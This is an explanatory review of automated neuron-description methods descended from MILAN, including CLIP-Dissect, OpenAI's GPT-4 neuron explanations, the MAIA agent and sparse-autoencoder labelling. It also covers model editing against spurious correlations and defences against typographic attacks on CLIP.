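| Model | Accuracy with random written labels |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 58.8% |
| 8 text neurons deleted, number chosen using validation data | 61.9% |
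| 13 text neurons deleted, number chosen using test data | 63.7% |
| Neurons of any kind deleted in the same order | less than 59.8% |

Deleting 13 neurons recovered 4.9 of the 11.1 points lost to the misleading labels (about 44%). But Hernandez and colleagues needed the test set to know when to stop, and someone fixing a real model wouldn't have that information. Their alternative rule, which stops just before validation accuracy begins its permanent decline, deletes eight neurons and recovers 3.1 points (about 28%). This is the fairer estimate of what the method can achieve, though it comes from a single trained model and amounts to 31 more correct answers out of 1,000.

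The most important comparison is in the last row of the table, where deleting the least important neurons regardless of their descriptions improved accuracy by less than one point, so MILAN's labels added useful information. Of the three experiments, only this one combined an intervention with a direct test of whether the descriptions helped.

The order of deletion may have limited the gain. Half of the validation images, like the training images, had the correct class written on them. A neuron that the model relied on heavily to read those labels would look important on the validation set, so the procedure would delete it late or not at all. It would first delete the text neurons that matter least when the text is correct, which may not be the ones that cause the most errors when the text is wrong.

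Hernandez and colleagues also knew that text was the problem, because they had added it to the images themselves. Someone who suspected this could compare each neuron's activation on images with and without text, without using descriptions, but they didn't compare MILAN with this simpler approach. Descriptions should be more valuable when nobody knows what to look for. The editing experiment doesn't test that, and neither does the audit, which began with a list of words about faces.

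### A satellite-image model

An experiment by Bai and colleagues shows how misleading a neuron's label can be. They used Describe-and-Dissect to edit a ResNet-50 that sorts satellite images into ten types of land cover, such as forest and highway. They looked for common words in the descriptions of neurons in the model's last block of layers, then deleted all the neurons whose descriptions shared a word.

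| Neurons deleted | Share of the last block | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 95.26% |
| "Fishing" | 41.65% | 95.26% |
| "Pink" or "purple" | 29.74% | 24.33% |

Deleting the "fishing" neurons did not change accuracy in any of the ten classes. The neurons were probably inactive on satellite images. Bai and colleagues had generated the descriptions from a mixture of satellite images and ordinary photographs, so "fishing" may describe how the neurons respond to pictures the model would not normally receive. Someone reading only the descriptions could easily conclude that fishing was a major theme of the model.

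Deleting the pink and purple neurons cut accuracy to zero in six classes, including forest and residential areas, but only from 95% to 88% for annual crops. Bai and colleagues call these colours spurious because they seem unrelated to the task. The deletion shows that the model depends on the neurons, but not that their link to the classes would fail on other images. To test that, Bai and colleagues would need images in which the colours no longer went with the same kinds of land, much as Hernandez and colleagues broke the link between the written label and the class. Bai and colleagues also report no random deletion of the same size for this model, so some of the drop in accuracy may come simply from losing 30% of the block.

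### Removing text-reading components from CLIP

The written-label experiment imitated a real weakness of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. CLIP learned to read text in images as well as recognise objects, and it may classify an apple labelled "iPod" as an iPod. Researchers call this a typographic attack. Recent defences also delete or suppress the components responsible, but they find those components by measuring responses to text, not by searching descriptions.

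Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, used a finer set of units in place of individual neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They set to zero the features that were more active on images with added text, along with other features pointing in similar directions. These made up 495 of 49,152 features, about 1%. Accuracy under attack rose from 54% to 79% on one benchmark and by four to six points on two others, while ordinary ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.7 points.

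Joseph and colleagues also tested whether these features are better targets for editing than neurons. One task was to classify the gender of people in photographs, where hair colour is a misleading clue. They measured accuracy on the group for which the model did worst. Deleting autoencoder features raised it from 77.8% to 81.1% in the best layers, while deleting neurons chosen in the same way raised it to 78.9% at most. On a task where the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird, deleting neurons didn't help in any layer, and deleting features added only about two points. Joseph and colleagues attribute the difference to polysemantic neurons, because deleting one also removes its other functions. The same problem probably limits edits based on MILAN, even when its descriptions are good.

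In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) instead targeted attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between parts of an image. They added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and ranked the heads by how much of their attention to the image fell on that area. They then went down the ranking and switched off each head whose removal improved accuracy under attack, stopping if ordinary accuracy would drop by a full point. This disabled at most about 10% of the heads and required no retraining. Accuracy rose by up to 22 points on a 100-class version of ImageNet with added text, and by up to 31 points on other typographic benchmarks.

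They then applied Dyslexify to a CLIP-based model for diagnosing skin lesions. Adding text to the images reduced the model's accuracy by up to 22%, and Dyslexify recovered up to 19.3 points. This test is much closer to practical use than a ten-class experiment. Dyslexify works best where the model doesn't need to read, because the edited model loses much of its ability to use text.

Hufe and colleagues needed labelled images to choose the heads. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) mostly did without them in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. They trained a sparse network to split each head's output into features, then used two scores to find the heads that read text. The Clarity Score measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another, according to CLIP. It tends to be low for text features, since a camera and a shop sign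 may have only their lettering in common. For the text attribution score, they added text to images and measured how much the features depended on the areas containing it.

The results below are averages over five sizes of CLIP. Defense-Prefix, an earlier method, adds a trained token to the text that CLIP compares with the image. The last three columns show results on benchmarks of typographic attacks.

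| Method | Ordinary images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Clarity Score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Text attribution score | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |
| Clarity Score, adaptive | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% |

The adaptive version suppresses a head only when the head's output is unusually strong compared with its output on text-free images. It protects somewhat less but barely reduces performance on ordinary images. Liu and colleagues note that Dyslexify did better in its developers' own tests, which used more data, and reached 72.2% on PAINT, slightly above Liu and colleagues' best result. Like MILAN, the Clarity Score starts from the images that activate a component, but it identifies text-reading heads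 without describing them in words.

*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) defines the aim of this work as finding a small set of components whose removal gives the most protection with the least harm to ordinary performance. MILAN's editing experiment had the same aim. The later methods achieve much larger gains, but they were designed for this one weakness. The results also aren't directly comparable because the models and tests differ.

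Even when the components are well chosen, deleting them can leave text information elsewhere in the model. Dyslexify stops the chosen heads from writing text information into CLIP's summary of the whole image, but Hufe and colleagues warn that many systems built on CLIP also use its representations of individual image patches, which can still carry the text. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) changes only the image, so it can protect commercial models whose neurons outsiders can't inspect. It finds text in the image that is likely to affect the answer, replaces it with two different irrelevant phrases, and checks whether the model's answers agree. Across four models that answer questions about images, it had a recovery rate of 67.9% to 75.0% and a harm rate of 0.5% to 1.1%.

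## What did later methods keep, and what did they change?

Most later methods kept MILAN's basic procedure of finding the inputs that excite a neuron most and describing what those inputs have in common. They changed which model writes the description, how to choose between candidates, and eventually what to describe. Researchers call this work automated interpretability, the use of AI models to explain parts of other AI models at scale. Some of it has documented links to MILAN through shared authors, citations or reused data, and some only resembles it.

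### General-purpose models in place of a trained captioner

MILAN's captioner learned from about 60,000 human descriptions, and improving it would mean collecting more. Oikarinen and Weng avoided this with CLIP-Dissect, which requires no training because it relies on CLIP.

CLIP-Dissect needs a collection of unlabelled images and a concept set, such as the 20,000 most common English words. CLIP measures how well every image matches every concept. CLIP-Dissect then records the neuron's average activation on each image and picks the concept whose match scores best fit those activations. One measure of fit that Oikarinen and Weng tried is weighted PMI. A concept t replaces MILAN's phrase, and the set B of images that activate the neuron most replaces MILAN's exemplar set. CLIP gives the probability of t for each image in B, and p(t|B) is the product of these probabilities. CLIP-Dissect computes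 p(t) by averaging p(t|B) over the neurons in the same layer.

MILAN penalises phrases that annotators often used for neurons in its seven training networks, while CLIP-Dissect penalises concepts that fit many neurons in the layer under study. If half of a layer's neurons responded to dogs, CLIP-Dissect would penalise "dog" heavily, but MILAN would penalise it by the same amount as in any other network.

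Multiplying probabilities is also very strict, since one image that CLIP misjudges can rule out a correct concept. Oikarinen and Weng's preferred version, SoftWPMI, treats membership of B as uncertain. The probability that an image belongs to B falls from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and each image x contributes this factor to the product:

1 + p(x in B) × (p(t|x) − 1)

Even if CLIP detects no match at all, the factor can't fall below 0.002 for the top image or 0.03 for the hundredth. With the 1,000 ImageNet class names as the concept set, SoftWPMI gave exactly the right label to an average of 77% of final-layer neurons across four image collections, compared with 61% for the strict version. The two versions also differed in λ and other settings, so soft membership may not explain the whole gain.

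The shared formula doesn't show that CLIP-Dissect is based on MILAN. Oikarinen and Weng, like Hernandez and colleagues, credit the formula to Wang and colleagues, and call MILAN a "contemporary" method that uses it differently.

CLIP-Dissect is much faster than MILAN. On the same type of graphics card, it described five layers of a ResNet-50 in 3 minutes 50 seconds, while MILAN took 55 minutes 30 seconds and Network Dissection more than four hours. It can also name things that don't appear in its images. Using CIFAR-100, which has no pictures of dogs, it found the right breed for 46 of 118 final-layer neurons that detect dog breeds. But it goes back to choosing descriptions from a list, which MILAN was designed to avoid, and it doesn't take into account where in the image the neuron is active. It also depends on CLIP, which may work poorly in specialised fields such as astronomy.

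Bai and colleagues wanted free-form descriptions without MILAN's training data, which they considered too small for it to work reliably on unfamiliar neurons. Their method, Describe-and-Dissect, combines three existing models:

1. It adds crops of the most active regions to the image collection, then selects the images and crops that activate the neuron most. BLIP, a general image captioner, describes each one separately.
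2. GPT-3.5 reads the captions and proposes five descriptions of what most of them share.
3. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, draws ten pictures for each description. Describe-and-Dissect runs all 50 through the network and ranks them by how strongly they activate the neuron. It picks a description using these ranks and the similarity of its pictures to the neuron's original top images.

MILAN also produces several candidates and re-ranks them, but it never tests them on the neuron. Describe-and-Dissect does test its candidates, which discourages vague descriptions without any PMI term. If a neuron responds only to dogs, many of the pictures generated for "animals" should fail to activate it. This effect is fairly weak, though, because only the five highest-ranked pictures for each description count towards its rank score, so a description can be wrong about half its pictures without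 lowering that score.

*DeViL* (2023) presents a model that turns the visual features of a single image into text. The paper also trains the model on MILANNOTATIONS, MILAN's set of human descriptions, by pooling the 15 masked images for each neuron, and compares its output with MILAN's. *MAMI* (2024), a paper on writing longer neuron captions, restates MILAN's PMI formula. Both papers draw directly on MILAN, whereas CLIP-Dissect's use of weighted PMI does not.

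### Scoring descriptions by prediction

MILAN learned to describe a set of images as a person would. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) instead judged a description by whether someone who had only that description could predict the neuron's activations. They applied this standard to GPT-2 XL, a language model whose neurons respond to text.

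Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain the procedure in *Automated Interpretability*. The researchers ran 50,000 text excerpts through GPT-2 XL and, for each neuron, kept the 20 that activated it most. GPT-4 received these excerpts, with the activation at each token (a word or part of a word), and wrote a short explanation. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, received only the explanation and some text, and predicted the activation at each token. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

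Bills and colleagues also devised a stricter score, which measures whether the predictions can stand in for the neuron inside the network:

ablation score = 1 − (change in output with simulated activations) / (change in output with the neuron's mean activation)

A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that does no better than a constant scores 0. This score took a lot of computation, so they mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

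GPT-4 generated explanations for all 307,200 neurons, but OpenAI reported that the "vast majority" scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanations based on the neurons' activations on them.

High scores can be misleading too. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, published later in 2023, tested whether a neuron was active on all the text that fitted its explanation and on no other text. It also used interventions to test whether the neuron played the causal role that the explanation implied. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates and "little to no causal efficacy".

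A team that included several of MILAN's developers called OpenAI's approach "MILAN-type" because it also describes a set of examples chosen in advance. The label fairly describes the shared procedure, but it doesn't show that OpenAI took the idea from MILAN, which OpenAI's summary of its work doesn't mention.

### Agents that run experiments

A researcher who thinks a neuron responds to bow ties could test the idea by comparing its responses to pictures of a dog with and without one. Four of MILAN's six developers helped build *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for systems that run such tests. *FIND* contains more than 2,000 functions with known behaviour for these systems to investigate. Some are mathematical formulas and some transform strings of letters. Others imitate parts of a language model, for example by giving a high value to words about a particular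 subject, or by returning a country's capital except for countries in one region.

An "automated interpretability agent" is a language model that can call the function on inputs of its choice. In one run, GPT-4 tried ordinary words and found that "car" scored 0.98 while "dog" and "house" scored almost zero. It then tried other kinds of transport, and "bus" scored 0.98 while "boat" and "helicopter" scored close to zero. From this, GPT-4 concluded that the function responds to ground transport, but the correct answer was road transport.

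Schwettmann and colleagues compared these agents with language models that saw only ten fixed examples, two related to the function and eight unrelated. They labelled this approach "MILAN", although it doesn't use MILAN's captioner or PMI. In a third setting, the agent saw the examples and then ran its own experiments. They scored each description by having another language model use it to pick the function's real behaviour from three options, so guessing would score about 0.33.

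| Function type and model | Experiments only | Fixed examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject areas, GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Subject areas, GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Factual relations, GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Factual relations, GPT-3.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Experiments alone often did worse than fixed examples. The agents tended to start with common words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds only to, say, arachnids. Finding relevant inputs was the hardest part of the search, and the fixed examples always included two. Experiments were most useful to GPT-4 on factual relations, where it had to find exceptions to a rule. Even the best agent working without examples failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately.

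The next system, MAIA, therefore used both. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues introduced it in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) to investigate vision models. Four of its seven developers, including Hernandez, had worked on MILAN, and the MIT CSAIL project page for MAIA presents MILAN as the group's earlier work.

MAIA is built around GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Given a question about a neuron, it writes short Python programs that call tools, then uses the results to choose the next test. It often starts by retrieving the 15 ImageNet images that activate the neuron most, with the active regions marked, much as MILAN does. It can then generate new images with Stable Diffusion or edit existing ones, for instance by adding antelope horns to a horse, and measure how the activation changes. To reduce confirmation bias, it can have a new instance of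 GPT-4V describe the images without access to the earlier experiments.

Rott Shaham and colleagues also tested MAIA on 85 artificial neurons with known behaviour, whose labels they derived from MILANNOTATIONS. Some responded to one concept, some to either of two, and some to one concept only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's 73% of the time, and rated them about as good as those written by human experts with the same tools.

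A test on spurious correlations helps separate the benefit of experiments from the benefit of a better model. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a classifier on four dog breeds, each usually shown against a particular background, and tested it with the backgrounds changed. They took 50 informative neurons, used each method to select those that respond to the dog rather than the background, and trained a new final classifier on the selected neurons.

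| Neurons used | Accuracy with changed backgrounds |
|---|---|
| All 50 | 77.9% |
| 23 selected with MILAN | 78.6% |
| 23 selected by GPT-4V from fixed examples | 69.0% |
| 22 selected by MAIA | 83.7% |

When GPT-4V saw only fixed examples, it did worse than the much older MILAN captioner, so MAIA's advantage probably came from the experiments it ran rather than from GPT-4V alone. But this evidence comes from one classifier and one artificial dataset.

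MAIA still needs supervision. The image editor sometimes removes the wrong object or changes too much of the picture, and MAIA can draw conclusions from too few images or favour its first idea. Its experiments change only the input, so they can show that a bow tie activates a neuron but not how that neuron affects the model's output.

Researchers have continued to develop such agents. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) introduces SAIA, which looks for the visual attributes a model relies on. Its programming interface is a modified version of MAIA's. SAIA can reuse results from earlier experiments in its code and works with newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), a coordinating agent assigns work to specialised agents, one to find features inside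 a language model and another to explain them.

The main obstacle to using agents like MAIA is cost. *AnyBottle* (2026), a paper on classifiers built on a small number of named concepts, contrasts these agents with methods such as MILAN that label everything in "a single, cheap pass". It describes MAIA as impractical for thousands of features but affordable once only a handful remain. *Open Source Automated Interpretability for Sparse Autoencoder Features*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, similarly proposes labelling everything with cheap methods, then using agents where those methods disagree.

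### From vision neurons to millions of features

Polysemantic neurons are a problem for every method so far, because no short phrase can describe them accurately. Bills and colleagues found evidence that neurons were often the wrong thing to describe. A network's activations at one layer form a vector, and each neuron is one axis of that space. They searched for other directions in the space that GPT-4 could explain well. In one layer, these directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the neurons, according to Atkinson and Feucht. Bills and colleagues had optimised the directions for this score, so some improvement was inevitable, but the gap is very large.

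Sparse autoencoders, which Joseph and colleagues used to edit CLIP, are a more general way to find such directions. Each feature that a sparse autoencoder learns is a direction that can combine many neurons, so it may represent one concept even when the individual neurons each respond to several.

Like a neuron, a feature has an activation on every input, so researchers can also describe it from its top examples. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* notes that researchers used an approach similar to OpenAI's on features from Claude. On Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such features, GPT-4o-mini labelled one feature of Llama 3.1 8B "phrases related to automation and automatic processes", a short description like those MILAN writes about images.

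Cost matters more because there are so many features to describe. The largest Llama 3.1 models could have hundreds of millions or more. In 2024 EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 to $8,500, depending on the model used, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

Some later work still described neurons rather than features. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at Transluce, an AI interpretability organisation, described all 458,752 neurons in the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about $21,000, or $0.046 per neuron. The last-listed author, Schwettmann, had co-developed MILAN and co-led MAIA. They cite MILAN, MAIA and OpenAI's work as precedents for describing neurons in open-ended language, and say they build on OpenAI's method.

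For each neuron, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o-mini wrote 25 descriptions based on the text excerpts that activated the neuron most. A smaller model, trained as a simulator, then predicted the neuron's activations from each description, and Choi and colleagues kept the description that led to the most accurate predictions. They treated strongly positive and strongly negative activations separately because these neurons can produce both.

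The simulator was tested on 20 strongly activating excerpts and five random ones. The random excerpts were meant to penalise broad descriptions, as MILAN's PMI term was. They are probably an easy test, because random text seldom contains anything closely related to what the neuron detects, so a description such as "animals" could still score well for a dog neuron. Early users of Transluce's tools also found they needed more precise descriptions, especially when adjusting neurons to change a model's behaviour.

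On 100 neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55. The expert wrote about three descriptions per neuron, while the model wrote 25, and the simulator had been trained on machine-written descriptions. With a simulator that had not been trained this way, the scores fell to 0.38 for the automated descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's. Choi and colleagues warn that a trained simulator may learn to give higher scores to descriptions that people find harder to understand.

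They continued to describe neurons because these descriptions were already useful and required no sparse autoencoder. But they found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible, which suggests polysemanticity remained a problem. Like MILAN, their method mostly describes what happens at a neuron's strongest activations, but some of the behaviour they wanted to understand depended on weaker ones.

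Recent work on models that handle both images and text still uses short labels, but gives them a smaller role. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, compared sparse-autoencoder features before and after a language model learned to use images. They selected features that had changed, responded to images, and were active more often on a particular task, such as judging where objects are. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a short description of each feature from its top examples. They scored each description on how well it classified held-out examples, using F1, which combines precision and recall. One label, "this neuron activates for facing direction relations", scored 0.8.

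This step closely resembles MILAN's procedure, but Batra and colleagues don't attribute it to MILAN. They reviewed the labels by hand and used them only as a qualitative check. Their main evidence about what the features do came from ablation. Removing individual spatial features lowered accuracy on related spatial questions by 6 to 31 percentage points but changed accuracy on general questions about images by no more than 1.5 points.
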